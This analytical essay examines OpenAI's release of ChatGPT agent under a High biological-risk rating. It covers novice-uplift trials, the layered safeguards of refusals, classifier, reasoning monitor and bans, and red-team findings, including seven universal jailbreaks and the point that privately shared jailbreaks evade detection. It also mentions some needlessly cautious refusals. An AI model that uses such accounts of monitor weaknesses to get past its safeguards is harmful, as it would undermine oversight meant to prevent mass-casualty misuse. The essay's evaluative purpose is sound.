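ChatGPT agent was the first product that OpenAI classified as High for biological risk, according to the Fortune article *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, welcomed the decision. Its consultant Nikki Teran praised OpenAI in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for acting without definitive evidence and for publishing so much detail. But Teran thought the real test would be how the protections worked in practice. It was still unclear how well they would withstand determined users, how OpenAI would vet researchers who needed fuller access, and how quickly it would catch someone with bad intentions.

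Those questions mattered more than they would have for earlier products, because OpenAI's case for release now depended on the safeguards. In April, the company wrote that its models had so far been safe to deploy even without safeguards, because of their own limitations. In July, ChatGPT agent might still have been too weak to be dangerous, but OpenAI could no longer count on that. If people got around an earlier model's refusals and monitors, OpenAI could reply that the model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but it had given up that argument for ChatGPT agent.

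OpenAI's Boaz Barak disagreed with skeptics who thought the biological risk was imaginary because models only repeat what people can find with a search engine. He wrote that this may have been true in 2024 but was "definitely not true today". Barak argued that the materials for a biological weapon are easier to obtain than those for a nuclear one, so safety depends more on how scarce the knowledge and laboratory skills are. Without mitigations, ChatGPT agent could give people some of the knowledge they lack.

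The expert ratings support Barak's conclusion about knowledge, but not the same conclusion about laboratory skills, which the experts thought novices would still lack. Barak also called the risk "very real", while acknowledging that OpenAI couldn't say for sure whether the model would enable a novice. These statements are consistent, because even a modest chance of a catastrophe is a real risk. Fortune went further, stating in its headline that the agent had the ability to aid the development of bioweapons, which OpenAI hadn't established.

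The High label committed OpenAI to safeguards that it expected to block some harmless biology questions, and it gave critics a public standard to hold the company to. These drawbacks count against the more cynical view that the warning was just marketing, meant to make the agent seem powerful by calling it dangerous. OpenAI certainly got publicity, and the label didn't stop or visibly delay the launch, but the company had easier ways to advertise the agent's intelligence.

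### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

Better evidence about novices came in February 2026, when *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomized trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that imitated stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Half could use the internet but not AI, and the other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations.

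This design matches OpenAI's definition of High fairly well because the participants were novices and the group without AI had roughly the tools available in 2021. The models included o3 from the start and GPT-5 from August, though the published list doesn't include ChatGPT agent.

AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

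Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. That range includes both no benefit and a benefit large enough to worry about.

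Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four of the tasks, with a larger share getting started and making progress, though few finished.

Hong and colleagues also found some reasons why the models didn't help more. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, so although participants with AI requested materials sooner, they were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

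This supports the seven experts, who told OpenAI in July that novices would still lack practical skills and that the model's errors would hold them back. It also makes OpenAI's April decision about o3 look reasonable. ChatGPT agent was close to o3 on most tests, so it probably wasn't far over the threshold in July 2025, if it was over it at all.

But the trial can't show that the precautions were unnecessary. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to analyze, and the participants had only four hours of training in using AI. Someone determined to cause harm might work for longer than eight weeks and learn to get more out of the models. On the other hand, the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as acquiring the materials, setting up a laboratory and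 combining the stages into one project.

Subject-matter experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of people without it would complete the core tasks. Both forecasts were far too high, and the expected doubling didn't appear. This is a reason to be cautious about expert opinion on how close a model is to the threshold, including the opinions OpenAI relied on in July.

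The trial began three weeks before ChatGPT agent launched, and Hong and colleagues published the results seven months after the launch. By then, OpenAI had replaced the models they tested. A company that releases a new model every few months can't wait for this kind of evidence each time, so it has to decide using quicker and much less reliable tests.

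## How strong were the biological safeguards?

OpenAI's safeguards were probably good enough to stop most novices who asked ChatGPT agent for help with a biological weapon. They were less certain to stop a skilled attacker who had weeks to look for a way around them. Testers found several workarounds before the launch, and OpenAI fixed them. The company accepted that someone might find another, and its case for releasing the agent relied partly on catching that person or correcting the weakness afterwards.

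### One request through the layers

OpenAI began with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. It planned for experts who might use ChatGPT agent to make or modify a known biological threat, as well as the novices described in its High threshold. Working with outside specialists, it listed the steps an attacker would have to complete and identified the essential ones where AI could help most. It concluded that an attacker would have to keep probing the system for weeks or months to cause severe harm.

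In the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI sorted the relevant biology into three main categories. Weaponization covers help unlikely to have any legitimate use. High-risk dual use covers practical help with designing, modifying or growing something that replicates, such as a virus. A vaccine developer may need this help as much as an attacker does. Low-risk dual use covers general explanations that wouldn't enable anyone to run an experiment. Teran described the scheme as a traffic light with red, yellow and green content.

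As a first safeguard, OpenAI trained the model to refuse weaponization requests and to answer dual-use requests only in general terms. If a user asks for detailed instructions for growing a particular virus in a laboratory, which is a high-risk dual-use request, the model should explain the science but leave out steps that someone could follow at a lab bench.

If the model writes the instructions anyway, a fast classifier checks whether the text is about biology, not whether it is dangerous. It passes anything biological to a slower reasoning monitor, a second model that decides which category the response belongs to and whether the user may see it. In this case the monitor should block the response. Both checks cover all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer.

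In the next layer, OpenAI scans conversations for signs that someone is trying to create a biological threat, and expert reviewers examine suspicious accounts and can ban them. OpenAI also tries to stop banned users from returning under new accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases. Such reports seem to be rare. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that OpenAI had banned users for asking about these subjects in summer 2025 but hadn't notified the authorities. OpenAI told the Journal that it notifies them when it considers a threat credible.

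If a jailbreak lets the instructions through, a separate team should fix the gap. The team looks for jailbreaks in the agent's traffic and on social media, checks that it can reproduce each one, and then updates the monitors, the policy or the model. OpenAI was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many harmful requests, because an attacker needs help with a long series of steps.

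OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) promised $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the agent to answer all ten of its biological and chemical test questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. OpenAI vetted the participants and required them to keep their findings confidential. Applications opened on launch day, but testing didn't begin until 29 July, five days after OpenAI finished rolling out the agent to Plus and Team subscribers.

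### Vetted researchers and stolen weights

These rules apply equally to vaccine researchers and terrorists. OpenAI proposed a trusted access program that would give vetted customers in biodefense and the life sciences detailed answers to dual-use questions, while still blocking weaponization requests. Before accepting a customer, OpenAI would consider the intended use and the customer's biosafety and security. It was still building the program in July, so at first legitimate researchers also got the restricted answers.

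All the safeguards also depend on people using the model on OpenAI's servers. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behavior, and someone who stole them could run the model without the monitors or the risk of a ban. They could also retrain it to stop refusing. A thief who got the helpful-only version, which OpenAI used for its capability tests, wouldn't need to retrain it.

OpenAI wrote that it protects the weights by restricting who can access them, securing its infrastructure, limiting what data can leave its systems, and monitoring for theft. It has teams that work on detecting intrusions, following outside threats, and preventing theft by employees.

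### What the component tests found

OpenAI tested each automated layer separately. The figures below show the share of responses that were safe for the model's training, and recall for the classifier and the monitor.

| Layer | Test material | Safe responses or recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Prompts from red teamers with relevant PhDs | 87.9% | not applicable |
| Model training | Filtered, mostly risky prompts resembling real use | 96.9% | not applicable |
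| Topic classifier | Text representative of real traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult biology cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

ChatGPT agent gave unsafe responses much less often than o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that the company hadn't rated High. The rates were 12.1% for ChatGPT agent and 22.1% for o4-mini on the red teamers' prompts, and 3.1% and 9.5% on the prompts resembling real use.

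The classifier's low precision does little harm, because a false alarm only sends harmless text to the second check. The monitor's precision matters more to users. On the difficult cases, about a third of the responses it flagged were acceptable. OpenAI chose this balance deliberately. Its expert red teamers also reported 25 cases in which the system seemed needlessly cautious.

For a rough idea of how the layers might work together, suppose that their failures are independent. The model gives an unsafe response to 12.1% of the hardest prompts. That response reaches the user if the classifier misses it (4.0%), or if the classifier passes it on and the monitor misses it (96.0% × 16.2%, or about 15.6%). The share of prompts that get past every automated layer is then:

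0.121 × (0.040 + 0.960 × 0.162) ≈ 0.024, or about 2.4%

With the prompts resembling real use, the same calculation gives about 0.6%.

At a rate of 2.4%, the safeguards protect well against a single question but less well against a persistent attacker. Someone who sent 30 of these prompts would have about an even chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. But one answer isn't enough to make a weapon. Someone who needed ten would have to send about 420 prompts on average, and the roughly 410 unsuccessful ones would give OpenAI many chances to notice the account. Bans are therefore an important part of the design, even though they don't prevent the first dangerous answer.

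### Why the real figure could be very different

OpenAI measured the three layers on different material, so the 2.4% isn't an estimate of the system's actual failure rate. The classifier's 96.0% recall was measured on ordinary traffic, where many people ask about biology openly. Its recall could be much lower on the red teamers' prompts.

The monitor's measured recall of 83.8% may be an underestimate. OpenAI filled the test with borderline cases and with jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, so the monitor's recall on more typical dangerous requests is probably higher. The checks also run at several points in a conversation, so they have more than one chance to catch a problem.

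It is also doubtful that the safeguards fail independently. A request that disguises its purpose well enough to get past the model may get past the monitor for the same reason. If the classifier and monitor missed every response that the model should have withheld, 12.1% of the hardest prompts would get through, about five times the figure above. Dependence could also help the monitor catch more failures, because when the model writes out explicit instructions, they may be unusually easy to detect.

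A bigger problem is that the calculation treats each prompt as a random draw from a fixed set, while a real attacker changes the request after each refusal and keeps whatever works. Someone with a universal jailbreak could succeed close to 100% of the time until OpenAI finds and fixes it, regardless of the average across everyone else's prompts.

OpenAI can still use component tests to see which layer to improve and whether a new version is better than the last. But these tests can't measure how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak, so OpenAI needed people to look for one.

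### What the attackers found

OpenAI gave a pre-release version of the product to 16 red teamers, all with biosafety-relevant PhDs. They submitted 110 sets of conversations they considered unsafe and 69 they thought deserved a closer look. Of these 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. Before launch, OpenAI either fixed each problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It didn't report how many submissions fell into each group.

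The red teamers' result mainly shows that experts could sometimes get seriously risky material out of the system shortly before its release. The figure of 16 out of 179 (about 9%) isn't a failure rate, because the red teamers chose what to submit and were working with early versions of the monitors.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, spent 40 hours over two weeks attacking the agent. It found three partial weaknesses, each of which got past some of the layers but not all. It concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested similarly. But it warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat the whole system. The test amounted to one working week for one person, whereas OpenAI's threat model concerns attackers who persist for weeks or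 months.

The most serious results came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI. Over four rounds of attacks and repairs, it found seven universal attacks. The institute began by testing o3 with an earlier set of safeguards, but the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven but had not yet given the institute the updated system for further testing when it published the system card.

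UK AISI had advantages that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI explained in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* that the institute could read the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, switch off particular safeguards, and keep attacking without being banned. This makes the seven attacks less alarming than they sound. It also meant that a few experts could find in weeks what might take outsiders much longer.

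Patching seven attacks doesn't show how many are left. OpenAI published only the total, but the number found in each round would help, because a count that fell from four to zero would be much more reassuring than one that stayed at about two.

Its September account provides some of the missing evidence. The testing continued through the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week, and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the problems were in how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful content enter or leave unchecked. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

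This is encouraging, but it means universal attacks were still possible after months of repairs. OpenAI's safeguards had made them harder to find and easier to notice. Whether that was enough depends on how reliably OpenAI would act on the warnings.

OpenAI also tested its normal review process on two days of the red teamers' traffic. The process flagged every active red teamer, and OpenAI's staff then banned the accounts. But OpenAI didn't report how long the bans took, how much dangerous material the red teamers had already obtained, or whether any of them tried to hide or come back under another account.

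### Could novices get useful help?

OpenAI also tested whether the agent, with its safeguards in place, helped people who knew little biology. After a trial run with experienced red teamers from outside biosafety, a contractor recruited people with backgrounds in other sciences, engineering or mathematics. These participants had at least a day to get used to the agent. Each then took two 60-minute quizzes, one with search engines but no language model and the other with ChatGPT agent.

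The quizzes each had 10 to 15 questions requiring long answers. One was about a toxin and the other about a bacterium. Graders gave partial credit for answers that were specific and complete. The average scores, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Bacterium | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

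People with the agent scored 5.8 points higher on the first quiz and 0.9 points lower on the second. Researchers often judge the size of a gap like this by dividing it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The result is called Cohen's d. If d is 0, the two groups had the same average score. If d is 0.6, the typical person with the agent did better than about 73% of the people without it.

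OpenAI designed the study to detect an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.6, which it called large. By the usual convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The confidence intervals imply a d of about 0.26 for the toxin quiz and −0.03 for the bacterium quiz.

OpenAI then tested whether the true effect was greater than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 for the first quiz and 0.99 for the second. A small p-value would have been evidence that the effect exceeded 0.6, while a large one can simply mean that the study was too small to detect such an effect. But these values are so close to 1 that testing in the opposite direction, for an effect below 0.6, would have given p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01. The study is therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect, and the evidence is stronger for the second quiz.

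The study does not rule out a moderate effect. For the toxin quiz, the 95% interval for the effect size d is roughly −0.2 to 0.7. If the agent really improved scores by 0.4 standard deviations, or about nine points on that quiz, a study of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about 45% of the time.

The average effect can also understate the risk of catastrophe, because an agent that did nothing for most people would still be dangerous if it helped a few a great deal. On the toxin quiz, scores varied about twice as much among people with the agent as among those without it. This may hint that the agent helped some people much more than others, but it could also be because the two groups contained different people. OpenAI didn't publish the individual scores that would help to settle this.

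The experiment also tested the safeguards much less severely than a real attack would, because participants had only an hour for each quiz. Neither quiz was about a virus, although the detailed attack scenario OpenAI developed with its experts involved a respiratory virus. The results support the modest conclusion that an inexperienced person couldn't quickly get a lot of dangerous help. OpenAI called the experiment an imperfect substitute for real conditions but said it gave "some additional reassurance".

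### OpenAI's case that this was enough

OpenAI's framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company argued that an attacker would need a universal jailbreak, because causing severe harm would take a long period of questioning. It said someone might discover one after launch, but that it would be hard to find and a person looking for one might get banned first. If a jailbreak became public, OpenAI expected to learn of it through the bounty or its own searches and fix it quickly.

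OpenAI also considered some smaller risks. A user might collect harmless-looking pieces of information over many sessions and combine them into something dangerous. OpenAI thought this unlikely to work because the novices in its experiment had gained so little. Forbidden material might also appear briefly in the agent's visible work, even if the monitor then blocked the final answer. OpenAI expected that this material would rarely be detailed enough to use.

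The main argument is sensible, and it doesn't require any single layer of safeguards to be perfect. It is strongest for a novice who has to find a jailbreak alone, because that person would set off many warnings while learning. UK AISI's experience suggests that even experts would set off many warnings.

But it is weaker against someone who gets the jailbreak from somebody else, because that person could skip most of the search, and with it most of the warnings. OpenAI's plan for public jailbreaks helps here if OpenAI fixes them quickly. It doesn't help much if a small group shares a jailbreak privately, because OpenAI would then have to notice it in the agent's traffic. The seven attacks worked on both o3 and early versions of ChatGPT agent, so a method developed on an older product might still work on a newer one.

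OpenAI's reply about gradual collection is less convincing, because such short quizzes can't show what someone could piece together over two months.

One of OpenAI's formal claims was that, with the safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm" in the ways it had considered. This claim is stronger than OpenAI's own argument supports, because if an undiscovered universal jailbreak might exist, OpenAI could reasonably claim at most that severe harm was very unlikely.

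How strong the safeguards had to be depends on how much hands-on skill a weapon requires. If most novices would fail in the laboratory anyway, imperfect safeguards may be enough. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that assessments which put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the kind people gain only through practice, may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. A single case in chemistry doesn't show that novices could do the same in virology, and few of the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues completed the core laboratory tasks. But a determined extremist may be very different from a typical study participant.

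### What outsiders couldn't check

The evidence is thinnest on the security of the model's weights. OpenAI's framework required High models to meet a security standard that included strict limits on access, continuous monitoring and regular independent audits. The July system card has a short section on security, but it doesn't explicitly state that OpenAI had met this standard.

That section also repeats an earlier description almost word for word. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) listed the same main controls in June, when the company considered all its released models to be below High. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI had strengthened its security since then or the controls were already good enough. Publishing details that could help a thief would be unwise, but a statement that an independent auditor had checked the controls against the High standard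 would have revealed very little.

The lack of targets is a similar problem. Under the framework, OpenAI should decide how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. The published results include one such target, a recall of at least 95% for the topic classifier, which got 96.0%. OpenAI gave no target for the monitor, so it's unclear whether 83.8% was a comfortable pass, a narrow one, or a shortfall that other layers made up for. The framework also suggests measuring how quickly OpenAI fixes a known jailbreak and how many accounts a red teamer can create without detection, but neither figure is in the system card. OpenAI called these measures examples rather than requirements, but its argument relied on quick repairs and effective bans, so these figures would have been among the most useful to publish.

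Some of this information may be in the internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI summarized for the public. But knowing how many hours a repair took would have given an attacker little help.

OpenAI also judged its own work. It wrote the policy that defined dangerous content, chose the testers, decided which of the 16 worrying submissions its policy allowed, and made the final decision to release the system. FAR.AI and UK AISI gave broadly favorable opinions on how hard the system was to break, but not on whether OpenAI should release it. The public received those opinions through OpenAI's summaries.

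None of this shows that the safeguards were inadequate. According to Fortune (2025), Barak considered it "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards. That is a good argument for having safeguards, but the decision to launch also required evidence that these were strong enough, and outsiders could examine only part of that evidence.

### Which parts depended on learning from use?

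In June 2025, OpenAI wrote that it wasn't acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological attack occurred before deciding what safeguards were sufficient. For ChatGPT agent, it trained the refusals, built the monitors and completed the main red teaming before launch.

However, OpenAI had already used early versions of the safeguards on o3 and other models below High. It wrote that it used what it learned from those deployments to significantly improve the technical systems and fix problems in how its human reviewers worked. This is a sensible use of iterative deployment, because a monitor's mistakes are much less dangerous when the model it monitors can't help much with a weapon. OpenAI didn't publish figures from before and after those changes, so it's hard to judge how much it learned.

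Other safeguards could work only after release. Account bans require real users, the repair team needed reports of new jailbreaks, and the bounty tested a product that subscribers were already using. OpenAI planned regular safety reviews of what these measures found. It accepted the risk of an unknown jailbreak partly because it could ban accounts and make repairs quickly, and both depended on how well it would respond after the launch.

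The framework lists another way to learn from use: release a High model to a small group, then widen access while watching carefully for abuse. OpenAI had introduced Operator in a similar way. But it didn't include a gradual release in its case for ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards, and millions of paying subscribers could use the agent within about a week.

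## Can releasing a product teach anything about rare catastrophes?

By releasing a product, a developer can learn a lot about frequent, visible mistakes but little about how likely a rare catastrophe is. Even after hundreds of millions of uses without a disaster, the risk could still be far too high. The developer can also learn who is trying to misuse the system and which safeguards they get past. Whether those lessons apply to the next model depends partly on how gradually AI improves, which OpenAI and its critics disagree about.

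### What learning by release assumes

The argument for learning by release makes four assumptions about the harms a system causes at each stage:

1. They are small enough to bear.
2. Someone notices them.
3. People can repair the damage and fix its cause.
4. They resemble the harms of the next stage, so the lessons carry over.

A mistaken grocery order fits all four fairly well. Geoffrey Fowler lost $31 and found out within minutes. A refund would have repaired the damage, and OpenAI could train later models to ask before every payment. A future agent that books flights may make more expensive mistakes, but paying without permission is the same kind of failure whatever the agent buys.

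A leaked inbox is a harder case. Society can bear one leak, even if it is very bad for the inbox's owner, but the same weakness could expose many people at once, and they may never notice. OpenAI can fix the weakness, as it did within a day when CAISI reported one, but it can't make the stolen emails private again. Some lessons should carry over, such as checking what an agent sends out, but a patch for one particular attack may be useless against the next.

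Help with a biological weapon fails the test of bearable harm, since OpenAI defines severe harm as at least thousands of people dead or gravely injured. The developer might not notice until people fell ill, and investigators might never connect the outbreak to an AI system. Banning the attacker's account wouldn't stop a contagious disease. The lesson might apply very well to the next model, but no developer should be willing to learn it this way.

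### How many clean uses would it take?

A developer might reply that it hopes to learn from the absence of catastrophes. If millions of people use an agent and nothing terrible happens, this is some evidence that the agent is safe. The strength of that evidence is fairly easy to work out.

Suppose that each use has the same small probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that *n* uses all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

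(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This "rule of three" gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. For example, if none of 300 patients has a particular complication, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100.

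The table shows what the rule implies for an agent that handles a million tasks a week. ChatGPT agent would have handled close to that many a few months after launch if each weekly user had given it one task a week.

| Rate to rule out | Clean uses needed | Time at a million tasks a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 30 weeks |
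| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | almost 6 years |

Even if only one task in 100 million caused a catastrophe, a million tasks a week would lead to one about every two years. There would be a 95% chance of at least one before the six-year test ended. OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke told Axios in June 2025 that even "one in 100,000 performance" wouldn't be enough for biological safeguards, and that the company needed something close to perfection.

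Self-driving cars show that releasing a product can provide very large samples when the harm is easier to see and bear. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) estimated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show it was at least as safe as American drivers, who had about one fatality per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars driving constantly more than 12 years, but 10,000 cars only six weeks. RAND concluded that widespread deployment would be the true test. By June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, and it calculated that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers.

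This worked because injuries are common enough to count and crashes are hard to miss. Society also already tolerates some crashes by human drivers, so a cautious company can start with a few cars and compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. Engineered epidemics have no similar background rate to use for comparison.

Even for cars, adding up the miles can be misleading. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025) points out that every software update and every change in road conditions may invalidate earlier experience. Agents like Operator have no six-year clean record, because OpenAI replaced their models within months.

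Most people who give an agent a task aren't trying to make a weapon, so their uneventful shopping tasks provide almost no evidence about what would happen if someone were. If one task in ten million came from a serious attacker, 300 million tasks would include only 30 attacks. Even if all 30 failed, the success rate per attack could still be about 10%. Attacks also aren't independent, because one jailbreak that spreads among a group can make all of their attempts succeed.

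### Harm that goes unseen

The rule of three also assumes that the developer would know if something had gone wrong. *Missing data as data* uses burglaries as an example. If 99% of a city's residents report that they haven't had a burglary, burglary is probably rare there, but the lack of reported burglaries is much less reassuring if only 10% of residents answer.

If a developer would learn of only one harm in ten, 300 million apparently clean uses provide only as much evidence as 30 million would if it learned of every harm. The developer could rule out a harm rate of one in 10 million, but not one in 100 million. This is a serious problem for inbox leaks, which victims often can't detect.

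How hard the developer looks also affects what it finds. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, notes that studies that actively look for side effects, for instance with checklists, find substantially more than studies that wait for patients to mention them. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators advise companies not to use the rate of spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is. An AI company that counts complaints will likewise find fewer failures than one that checks a sample of completed tasks.

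A biological attack would be hard to overlook, but it could come long after the conversations that helped the attacker. OpenAI expected an attacker to need weeks or months of questions, and the laboratory work could take much longer. Recent uses therefore provide little evidence of safety, and most uses of a growing product are recent. If use doubles every six months and a harm takes a year to appear, only about a quarter of all uses have had time to cause visible harm. The upper limit on the rate is then about four times the one given by the simple rule.

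### What release can still reveal

The best reply is that a developer can learn about a catastrophe before one happens. Many things have to go wrong before an AI system contributes to a biological attack, and some of them happen much more often than attacks do. Releasing the product can show the developer how many people ask for dangerous help, which jailbreaks they try, and how close they come to succeeding.

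The chance that a task leads to catastrophe is the product of the chance that it is a serious attempt, the chance that the attempt gets past the safeguards, and the chance that the attacker can turn the resulting help into a weapon. If these were one in ten million, one in 50 and one in 100, the product would be one in 50 billion, far lower than anyone could show by counting uneventful tasks. A company can learn about attempts and jailbreaks from its users, and laboratory trials like the one by Hong and colleagues provide some evidence on the last step.

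These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. The people who get past the safeguards may be unusually skilled in the laboratory. If one in five of them could make a weapon, instead of one in 100, the overall risk would be 20 times as high. A developer's data also includes only the attempts it detects, so the most skillful attackers are likely to be missing.

Engineers faced a similar problem with aircraft software, some of which was required to have less than one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that combining several kinds of evidence supported stronger claims than any one kind, but that those claims often still fell short of the requirement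 by several orders of magnitude. A company could then deploy the system with limited confidence or not deploy it. It could also set a less strict requirement at first, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it should openly call this a decision about acceptable risk and not overstate the technical evidence.

Their point also applies to approval before release. A few weeks of red teaming can't show that a failure rate is tiny any better than a few weeks of public use can. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had to rely on an argument about how an attack would unfold and where its safeguards would interrupt it.

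OpenAI's own account of iterative deployment allows for dangers that can't be studied through release. In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize, and that when it can't observe dangerous behavior in the real world, it looks for ways to study it in secure environments. It also expected that it might one day have to restrict a risky model to constrained settings or trusted users.

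Restricting access makes each of the assumptions about harm easier to satisfy, because fewer people can cause harm and the developer can watch them more closely and withdraw the model quickly. But it also changes what the developer can learn. A thousand vetted vaccine researchers can show which refusals get in the way of useful work, but they are a poor sample of the people OpenAI is worried about.

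### The dispute over GPT-2

The March statement also started an argument about when a developer should be cautious. OpenAI had said it withheld GPT-2 because it then believed AGI would arrive in one sudden jump.

Miles Brundage, who was closely involved in discussions about releasing GPT-2, accused OpenAI of rewriting history. He praised most of the statement but wrote that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. Brundage wrote that none of this was based on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

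The history of GPT-2's staged release mostly supports Brundage. OpenAI first withheld the full model because of harms it had only imagined, but starting small when the harms are unknown is part of iterative deployment. OpenAI did much the same with Operator.

Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof he thought the new version of the story set up, under which people who raise concerns are alarmist and a company needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it stops releasing models. He called this "a very dangerous mentality" for advanced AI.

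Waiting for evidence of harm is fairly reasonable for grocery orders, since the evidence arrives quickly and the harm is small. It would be a bad rule for catastrophes, because an unacceptable risk can produce no incidents for years. Four months later, OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that they were needed, so it wasn't following that rule. Brundage's warning would apply to any company that treated a clean record as proof of safety, but it doesn't describe this decision.

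Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raised a different concern with Nolan. He thought iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time, and he wasn't convinced that OpenAI's next systems would change so little. ChatGPT agent is a good example of his concern. Its model and several of its tools were new, so experience with Operator covered only part of the release.

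### Does AI improve gradually enough?

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, argues that OpenAI is far too confident that progress will be continuous. He worries about "phase changes", in which a new model makes existing precautions ineffective or creates threats they weren't designed for, though he doesn't expect an instant leap from useless systems to AGI. He suggests that GPT-3, GPT-4, o1 and deep research may already have been phase changes.

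He also draws a different lesson from GPT-2 than OpenAI did. Critics wanted OpenAI to publish the whole model immediately, although nobody knew how people would use it. Its release turned out to be harmless, but OpenAI could learn this in steps while it could still change course. If AI is improving exponentially, a developer that responds only to effects it can already see will respond too late.

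Mowshowitz worries most that safety methods may stop working at about the same time as their failure becomes much more dangerous, because greater capability could cause both. Layers of safeguards would then fail together, and a record built with weaker models would help little. He nevertheless supported iterative deployment for the systems of early 2025, as long as developers also used it to work out when to stop. OpenAI showed that it can hold a model back when it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 (Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026)).

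Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the most detailed defense of continuity. It assumes that general capabilities improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort, but not that they improve smoothly over time. If AI systems begin to do much of the research, capabilities could improve very suddenly while still keeping pace with research effort.

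DeepMind's researchers give four reasons for this assumption:

- Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are already trying to improve. A breakthrough on one part of the problem usually leaves other parts holding back the whole.
- Scores on broad benchmarks are fairly predictable. One study they cite predicted average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that trained the model it was predicting.
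- Sudden gains do occur on narrow tasks, but models almost never go from guessing to more than 90% correct in a single step up in scale.
- They don't find the specific proposals for how a future jump might happen very likely.

DeepMind's researchers can tolerate some surprises in what a model can do, provided these aren't too large, frequent or general. Severe harms usually require someone to carry out a complicated plan, so a sudden improvement at one step may not matter much if the model is still bad at the others. This fits the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI seemed to help people start and make progress, but few of them finished. DeepMind's researchers also think iterative deployment can help find surprises, because a company's users are likely to discover capabilities its staff missed.

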